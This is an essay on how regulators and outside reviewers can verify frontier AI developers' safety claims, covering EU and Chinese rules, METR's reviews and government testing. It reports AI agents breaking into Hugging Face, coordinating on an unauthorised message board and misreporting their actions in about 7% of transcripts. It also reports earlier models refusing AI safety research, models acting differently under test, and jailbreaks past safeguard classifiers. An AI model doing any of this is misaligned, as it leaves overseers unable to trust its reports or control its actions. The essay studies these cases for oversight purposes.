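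In 2025, a national standard replaced TC260-003. The new standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November. Like its predecessor, it has separate requirements for training data, models and safety measures. Its assessment methods are in an annex marked "informative", meaning they are guidance, and the State Administration for Market Regulation classes the whole standard as recommended. Compliance is therefore formally voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow the standard still has to satisfy the CAC.

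### Two ways of checking legality

The European and Chinese rules ask some of the same legal questions, but they leave different amounts to the developer's word.

| Subject | EU, high-risk system | EU, general-purpose model | China, public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | The provider documents where the data came from; a notified body, if there is one, can inspect the data | The provider publishes a summary | The provider keeps a licence, contract or collection record for each source |
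| Personal data | The provider declares that it complies with data protection law | Data protection authorities enforce their own law separately | The provider needs consent or another legal basis, and separate consent for sensitive data |
| Copyright | Not part of the assessment | The provider adopts a policy and respects owners' refusals | The provider looks for infringements before training and handles complaints |
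| Prohibited uses | Authorities enforce the bans, mostly after release | The bans apply to systems built on the model | The provider tests for prohibited content, and officials can test again |

In Europe, even a strict notified body checks a system against only some of the laws that apply to it. It assesses compliance with the AI Act's own requirements, such as whether the training data are relevant and representative. The provider must state in its declaration of conformity that the system complies with data protection law, but the AI Act doesn't require the notified body to check the facts behind that statement.

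Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, the AI Office should monitor whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data, without checking the data work by work for copyright compliance. The office can detect a missing summary, as it did with more than 30 companies, much more easily than a false one. Authors and publishers may recognise their own material in a summary and sue, but how far copyright law allows training is still disputed in court.

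The newest European ban shows that deciding whether a system is legal can require checking whether the developer's claims are true. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and any system that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A lawyer reading Alder's documents couldn't tell whether an image generator was legal under that rule, because somebody would have to try to get past its filters to find out.

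China's rules go into more detail about data sources. Under TC260-003, a company must sample each source before collecting from it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It can't collect from websites whose owners have clearly refused, for instance through a robots.txt file that bars automated collection. An official can ask to see the contract or licence for a particular data set, which is a far more concrete check than asking whether the company "respects copyright".

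Detailed requirements don't guarantee that anyone checks compliance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translates Chinese policy documents, notes in its *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* that the final 2025 standard adds procedures for personal data and copyrighted works. CSET adds that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are. A provincial office can read a sample of contracts but is unlikely to trace billions of web pages to their owners.

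TC260-003 makes individuals answerable for the legal claims. If a company assesses itself, three people must sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment, and the person in charge of the part on legality. An authority elsewhere could easily copy this rule, which gives a lawyer who has to sign personally a reason to ask the engineers where the data came from.

### Criticisms and replies

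Critics of the European approach object mainly to how much it relies on self-assessment. In November 2026, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter with researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they point out that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

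Recital 125 of the AI Act explains why providers assess their own systems as a general rule. Outside certifiers had more experience with product safety than with AI, so the legislators limited their role, at least at first. That was a fair description of the certifiers, but it is a weaker argument for relying on developers, who have as little experience of the new rules and more to gain from a favourable result. A better argument for self-assessment is that thousands of recruitment and credit tools could overwhelm the few notified bodies, and a long queue would keep useful systems off the market. This argument doesn't apply to frontier models, because so few companies make them.

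Staffing may be the main constraint on checking frontier models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has responded in part. The 2026 amendments require it to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) also announced a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, who can help the AI Office decide what to test but do not replace the people needed to run the tests.

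In China, the authority does test the models, and the main objection is to what it tests for. CSET translated a draft standard for training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that shows China in an unflattering light. A Chinese filing number is therefore partly evidence that a model avoids political statements the government dislikes. A foreign buyer can learn little from it about whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

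One objection to China's filing system is that officials can use it to refuse a model for giving truthful answers. Defenders can reply that most of the 31 risks are not political, that the test for excessive refusals limits how much a company can block, and that hundreds of services have passed. These points show that the system is workable and covers more than censorship, but they don't rebut the objection.

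The other objection is that the process is opaque. The CAC has a good reason to keep its questions secret, since developers would otherwise train their models to answer exactly those questions, but it could still tell a company which kinds of answer failed. The company in Hangzhou had to guess, whereas a European notified body that refuses a certificate will have to explain why in detail.

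## Outside reviews of frontier developers' safety claims

Some frontier developers have let outsiders examine their safety claims without any law requiring it. The developer argues in writing that a model is safe enough, and the reviewers look for mistakes. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has published unusually detailed accounts of how it conducts these reviews. METR can't stop a release or demand a document, but its reviews give a good idea of what qualified outsiders can establish in a few weeks and what they have to take on trust.

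### Claims, arguments and evidence

The documents that METR reviews are similar to safety cases, as are the model reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office. A safety case consists of a main claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the argument has to be defensible.

Suppose Alder claims that releasing Alder-4 won't make a biological attack noticeably more likely. It supports this with two smaller claims: the model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter blocks 99% of them. Its evidence for each is a set of test results. Alder then argues that a dangerous request has to get past both the model and the filter, so only 5% of 1%, or one request in 2,000, will succeed.

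A reviewer could confirm both test results and still reject the conclusion. Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the model and the filter fail independently. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the model, one request in 100 will succeed, which is 20 times the rate obtained by multiplying. The reviewer should therefore ask Alder to test the model and filter together. The reviewer would also check whether the evidence comes from an earlier version of the model, whether Alder has overlooked a danger, and whether any claim is too vague for a test to disprove.

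Britain's nuclear industry developed such documents after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Britain later required them for offshore oil and gas installations, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to work out what could go wrong at its own site, and the regulator judges its reasoning. This approach suits a new technology, because nobody yet knows enough to write a complete list of rules, but it works only if the operator really tries to find the dangers.

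In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

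On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because models' behaviour becomes more complex and harder to analyse rigorously as their abilities grow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had also proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

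By November OpenAI had started using safety cases itself, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI names two possible reviewers, its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board, but neither is a substitute for an outside reviewer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

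Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considers whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed each time that the risk was low but disputed some of Anthropic's reasons.

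| | Opus 4 and 4.1: sabotage | Opus 4.6: sabotage | Opus 4.6: automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 |
| Who had access at METR | A small team, later all of the core staff | A small team | A small team |
| Non-public material | Full report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Supplement with survey questions, internal review and monitoring results |
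| Anthropic's control over METR's text | Could check it for confidential material; changed nothing | Could redact or veto it; METR reworded one minor point | Could redact or veto it; did neither |
| METR's main objection | Anthropic was too confident that it would notice hidden bad intentions | Evidence about the model's goals and the limits of its abilities was weak | The evidence didn't establish the conclusion |

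The 2025 review led Anthropic to correct a claim about how it had trained its own model. Frontier models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training has rewarded or penalised a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave things out. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only read the report would probably have accepted the original claim.

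That answer came from a checklist of assumptions that METR had asked Anthropic to confirm, including that Anthropic hadn't trained the model to conceal a relevant ability and that METR's access was good enough to draw out the model's best performance. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. Any authority could copy this at almost no cost.

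METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact other employees too, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but this is weak evidence because one employee may know little about most of the items. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into its newer models. A licensing authority could choose whom to interview and demand the records behind the estimates.

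METR raised two major objections in its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It thought Anthropic's tests of the model's goals were weaker evidence than Anthropic believed, partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. It also found very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do without human help.

For that limit, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model, given better software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered differently, with three saying this was likely and two saying it was already possible, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR warned that people might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer in conversation, although in its later review it found no reason to think the pressure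 had been strong.

The survey had other problems. The lowest probability on the form was "less than 50%", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would tick the same box as one who put it at zero. METR (2026) explained in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had also counted one employee as a "no" even though they never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

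METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information without this outside evidence. A licensing authority would have to decide before release, so it couldn't rely on months of public use.

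Anthropic's right to veto the two 2026 reviews is also a problem, even though Anthropic didn't use it. Anthropic had agreed to let METR reveal that each review was under way, so the public might have noticed if one had never appeared, but outsiders wouldn't have known what it contained. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. METR also dropped or softened some objections after private explanations from Anthropic, and readers have to trust METR's judgement about them.

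Another weakness is that outside reviews like these happen only when somebody asks for one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but hadn't. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did agree to join the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. A check that begins only when a company wants to sell a model would miss that danger.

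### Six days at OpenAI

Investigating an incident requires different evidence from reviewing a risk report. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its premises, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

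OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could have missed agents that had helped in less obvious ways. METR described this limitation in its drafts, and OpenAI responded with a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by searching for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

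METR then tested whether anything important was missing from its transcripts. It took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An authority could check a developer's test results the same way, by picking random entries from the computing logs and asking for the matching test. This is a good way to detect omissions because the developer would have to remove an event from both sets of records to hide it.

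The outside researchers spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but they still couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that the researchers failed to notice for some time.

The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule out that it had. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR had recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews. An authority that uses AI to read applications should probably do the same, and include at least one model that the applicant didn't make.

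OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked METR to add. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. METR didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and didn't try to confirm it, so its findings are not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

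OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR disclosed where important redactions occurred, and it changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments. It stood by its conclusions but admitted that some of its decisions took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A reviewer can therefore feel pressure to please a company even if the company isn't paying it. Officials with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

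According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants much deeper access in future investigations, including the ability to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A statute that gives an authority 60 days to decide, as the American drug law of 1938 did, should therefore let the authority pause the deadline if an incident happens during the review.

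### Government tests before release

Government testers have examined some models early enough to inform a decision about release. The main testers are the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, which also takes part in the federal review of frontier models in 2026. In late 2024, the British institute and CAISI's predecessor published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered each model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development.

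The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards, and the American testers got past the built-in ones in most cases. Anthropic released the model, which it had judged not dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The testers could not require changes, and they described their findings as preliminary because their time and resources were limited. Both models are now long out of date, so the results mainly illustrate how the arrangement works.

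Test results from government bodies can also make a developer's own report more complete. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the British institute's tests. But an authority would still have to inspect the company as well as test the model.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees that a model has "passed an audit" needs to know what the auditors checked and what they assumed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear:

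- At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. A reader can conclude that the system seemed to have the stated properties, provided that the company's information was accurate.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. A reader can draw some conclusions about how the company operates as well as about one system.
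- At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted and examine the company's systems, procedures and risks more fully. A reader has to make fewer assumptions about whether the company was honest.
- At AAL-4, auditors verify the company's claims continuously and can rule out deception on any matter important enough to affect the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice at AAL-1. They recommend that level for frontier AI in general, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. Some of them work for METR or other organisations that assess AI, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows. But they make only modest claims about what today's audits can show.

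A licensing authority could demand documents that a private auditor has to request, which would remove some of the organisational obstacles but not the technical ones. If Brundage and colleagues are right, no authority could currently promise that a licensed developer hasn't deceived it. A statute that required such a finding would either stop all licensing or encourage officials to certify something they didn't know.

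The levels also don't show how long a conclusion will remain true. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. In a licence, Alder's permission to offer Alder-4 with a certain set of tools could lapse if Alder added another tool without telling the authority.

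### Matching the model and the records

To enforce such a condition, the authority must be able to tell which model customers are using. If Alder publishes the model's weights, anyone can download the files, compute their cryptographic hash (a short code that identifies them) and compare it with the one on the licence. But if Alder keeps the model on its own computers, customers see only the model's answers, so Alder could show the authority the approved files and run different ones.

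Secure hardware could help to prevent this. In confidential computing, a protected area of a chip hides the data and program inside it, even from the computer's owner. The chip can also compute a hash of what it has loaded and sign it with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the one in the licence, the approved model was loaded on that chip. A customer's software would have to check this for each connection, because Alder could use the approved model on some machines and a different one on others.

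Confidential computing could also protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets during a test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how the two would first agree on a program that each could inspect. The developer would then supply its model and the evaluator its questions, and each would learn only the result. The most recent chips can already support some checks of this kind, but the board warns that they may not be secure against every government.

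Outside reviews could be used to check scores that only the developer can currently verify. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its models' scores, but that they came from its internal code and third parties couldn't verify them.

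An authority could score a model without seeing its weights by running its own code on a secret text inside a protected chip. It would know the score was genuine, but the score might still measure danger poorly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

Training records are harder to verify than a finished model. Suppose a developer called Alder saves a copy of its model, Alder-4, at 1,000 points during training. Each time, it sends the licensing authority a hash of the saved model and of the data used since the last copy. If Alder later changes a record, the record will no longer match its hash. But the hashes show only that the records haven't changed since Alder sent the hashes, so a record that was false from the start would still match.

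To test whether the records were true, the authority could start from one saved copy, train it on the data that Alder listed and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. Repeating ten of the 1,000 stages would take about 1% of the original computing power. The results might differ slightly even if Alder was honest, because large groups of chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. The authority would therefore need a rule for how close the results must be. If Alder had used secret data in only five stages, the authority would have about a 5% chance of picking at least one of them. This kind of check is still mainly a research idea.

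An AI system might also falsify the records. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it examined at OpenAI contained actions the agents had deliberately misreported. The cases it found were small experiments, but they are a good reason to keep logs on systems the model can't reach.

The available methods differ greatly in how soon an authority could use them:

| Method | What it can confirm | Readiness |
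|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | That two files are identical, or that a record hasn't changed | In everyday use for software |
| Confidential computing | That an agreed program ran on a particular model | Some uses possible with recent chips |
| Reports from companies that rent out computing power | Who is planning a large training run, and where | Technically feasible, but needs political agreement |
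| Tamper-detecting power and network meters | How much energy the chips used and how they communicated, but not what they computed | Could be added to existing equipment |
| Verification built into new chips | Potentially any property of the computation | At least a few years away |

Experts disagree sharply about hardware checks between rival governments. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, optimists expect them to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think they are impossible. A national authority has an easier task, because it can send inspectors into a data centre and question the staff. But a developer could rent computers in another country, so the authority would need help from foreign governments or from the companies that own those computers.

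### What 299 successful tests can prove

Even with the right model and genuine records, the authority has to decide how many tests are enough. Suppose Alder claims that Alder-4 gives a dangerous answer to at most 1% of a certain kind of question. The authority picks questions at random, and the model answers all of them safely. How many questions must the authority ask before it can accept the claim with 95% confidence?

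If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the model would have a 99% chance of passing each test. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests would be 0.99ⁿ. The authority wants enough tests to make this chance no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, the authority needs 299 tests without a failure. For a maximum failure rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. The number of tests is roughly three divided by the failure rate the authority wants to rule out, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. That is manageable if software can grade the answers, but it may be impossible if each test takes an expert a week.

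A good model can also fail this test. Suppose Alder-4 fails only 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the rate Alder claimed. It would still have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests (1 − 0.999²⁹⁹). If the authority wants to allow one failure and keep the same confidence, it needs 473 tests. It should choose the number of tests before it sees any results.

The tests also have to be independent. If Alder writes ten versions of each of 30 questions, it has 300 questions, but the model may treat all ten versions of a question the same way. In the worst case, the authority learns only as much as it would from 30 tests. Even if the model never fails, the authority can then be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

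Attackers cause a more serious problem, because the calculation assumes that users' questions come from the same mix as the test questions. At a failure rate of 0.1%, even someone trying questions at random has about a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in 1,000 attempts. A real attacker can do better by learning from each refusal. Once one person finds a method that works, others can copy it, and it may work almost every time even though the failure rate on the original test questions is still 0.1%.

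The authority can hire skilled attackers, because running more random tests won't solve this problem. It can record how long they worked, what access they had and whether they succeeded. If ten specialists spend 100 hours each without getting a dangerous answer, a successful attack probably takes considerable skill or effort. But the authority can't convert those 1,000 hours into a failure rate, because a new method could succeed tomorrow. Alder could more accurately claim that Alder-4 resisted a stated amount of expert effort, and the licence could require Alder to report and fix any successful attack that people discover later.

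## The US government's review of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced a frontier model off the market after researchers found a way past some of its safeguards. Over the following months, officials asked a second developer to limit a launch, wrote a review procedure that they didn't publish, and agreed with six companies on a deadline for hiring outside auditors. Because they had no licensing statute, much of what a licensing authority would normally publish, such as its standards and reasons, is missing or known only from leaks and the companies' accounts.

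### The order of 2 June

The government's immediate concern was Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing because of worries about American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

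President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that threshold. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, which receive the model early. The government may therefore see a model well before the public does.

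The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities. The order does not indicate that Alder-4 would count as a covered model if it were useless for hacking but good at designing pathogens. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so Alder might never learn how its model scored.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". The signed text rules that out. Its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licence or clearance before release, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Under the order alone, Alder can file nothing and still release its model without consequence.

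### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. The release depended on Anthropic's claim that these safeguards would keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities.

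Anthropic had evidence for this claim. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping attack the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had never claimed that narrower jailbreaks were impossible.

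At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited export-control laws but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

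The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later reported that it had given the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

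This was the right comparison because it helps show what a model adds to the tools people already have. But the company with the most to gain from the result ran the test, and the comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Someone who could get past the classifiers might have used the same technique on harder targets, where weaker models would fail. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. An authority would want to test that claim itself before accepting or rejecting it.

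It is unclear whether the government did so before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing body. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He also said that no other department had to approve the letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences.

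Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that's accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had supposedly justified the order, though they may have reached this view only after the order. The public knows of their view only through Anthropic.

Officials may have had another reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. In that case, better safeguards might not have helped Anthropic much, because officials were waiting for their own defences to improve. Developers need to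 know whether they are expected to improve their safeguards or whether officials are waiting to improve the government's own security.

### Getting the models back

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that the model would reach the wrong users, and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense if the department cared mainly about who was using the model.

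Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes the reasons given in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The department had also updated its evaluation of the diversion risk. It reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

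Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. A drawback of the settlement for Fable's users is that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Nobody has published the level of risk that the department would accept, or the test result that persuaded it.

Anthropic could have applied for a licence or sued, but it chose to negotiate. One of its customers, Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

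Legion had a serious argument that the department had exceeded its powers. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat this as a release of the technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have that power.

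The department's best reply is probably that people can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay points out that engineers can also sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release. The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited also covers only certain countries, such as China and Russia, while his letter covered Canadians too.

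No court decided any of this. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. A government that uses a doubtful power for less than three weeks may never have to defend it in court.

### GPT-5.6 and the polite request

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, its next series of models, but on 26 June, the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, it released the series to only about 20 partners. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the government had requested the limited release. The request came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer.

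OpenAI claimed that Sol, the strongest of the three models, was below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's own safety framework. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. No official has said publicly whether the government doubted OpenAI's claim that Sol was below "Critical" or doubted something else.

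The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, Axios reported. OpenAI had complied but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. It had no decision to appeal, because it had formally agreed to a request.

The decisions on the two companies' models compare as follows:

| | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Lifting of the order, 30 June | GPT-5.6: limits on 26 June, clearance on 8 July |
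|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | That Fable's safeguards keep Mythos's hacking abilities from the public | That new safeguards and promises were enough | Not public |
| Who tested it | Amazon's researchers; any government test of their findings before the order is not public | Anthropic and CAISI | OpenAI and outside testers; any government results are not public |
| Standard | Not public | "Diversion risk", with no published threshold | Not public |
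| Reasons given | Legal provisions only | Anthropic's commitments and a new risk evaluation | None published |
| Appeal | Licence application or lawsuit; no court ruled | Not needed, but the department can reimpose the controls | None, because OpenAI had agreed |

### The framework nobody outside can read

The 60 days in the executive order ran out at the start of August. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the exact review process and the definition of a frontier model among the remaining unknowns. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

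A developer that already talks to the White House may know roughly what the framework requires, but a smaller company training its first very capable model can't look up whether the framework is likely to cover its model, how long a review normally takes, or what would make officials ask for a restricted launch.

### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September, the heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on how models behave, but it seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

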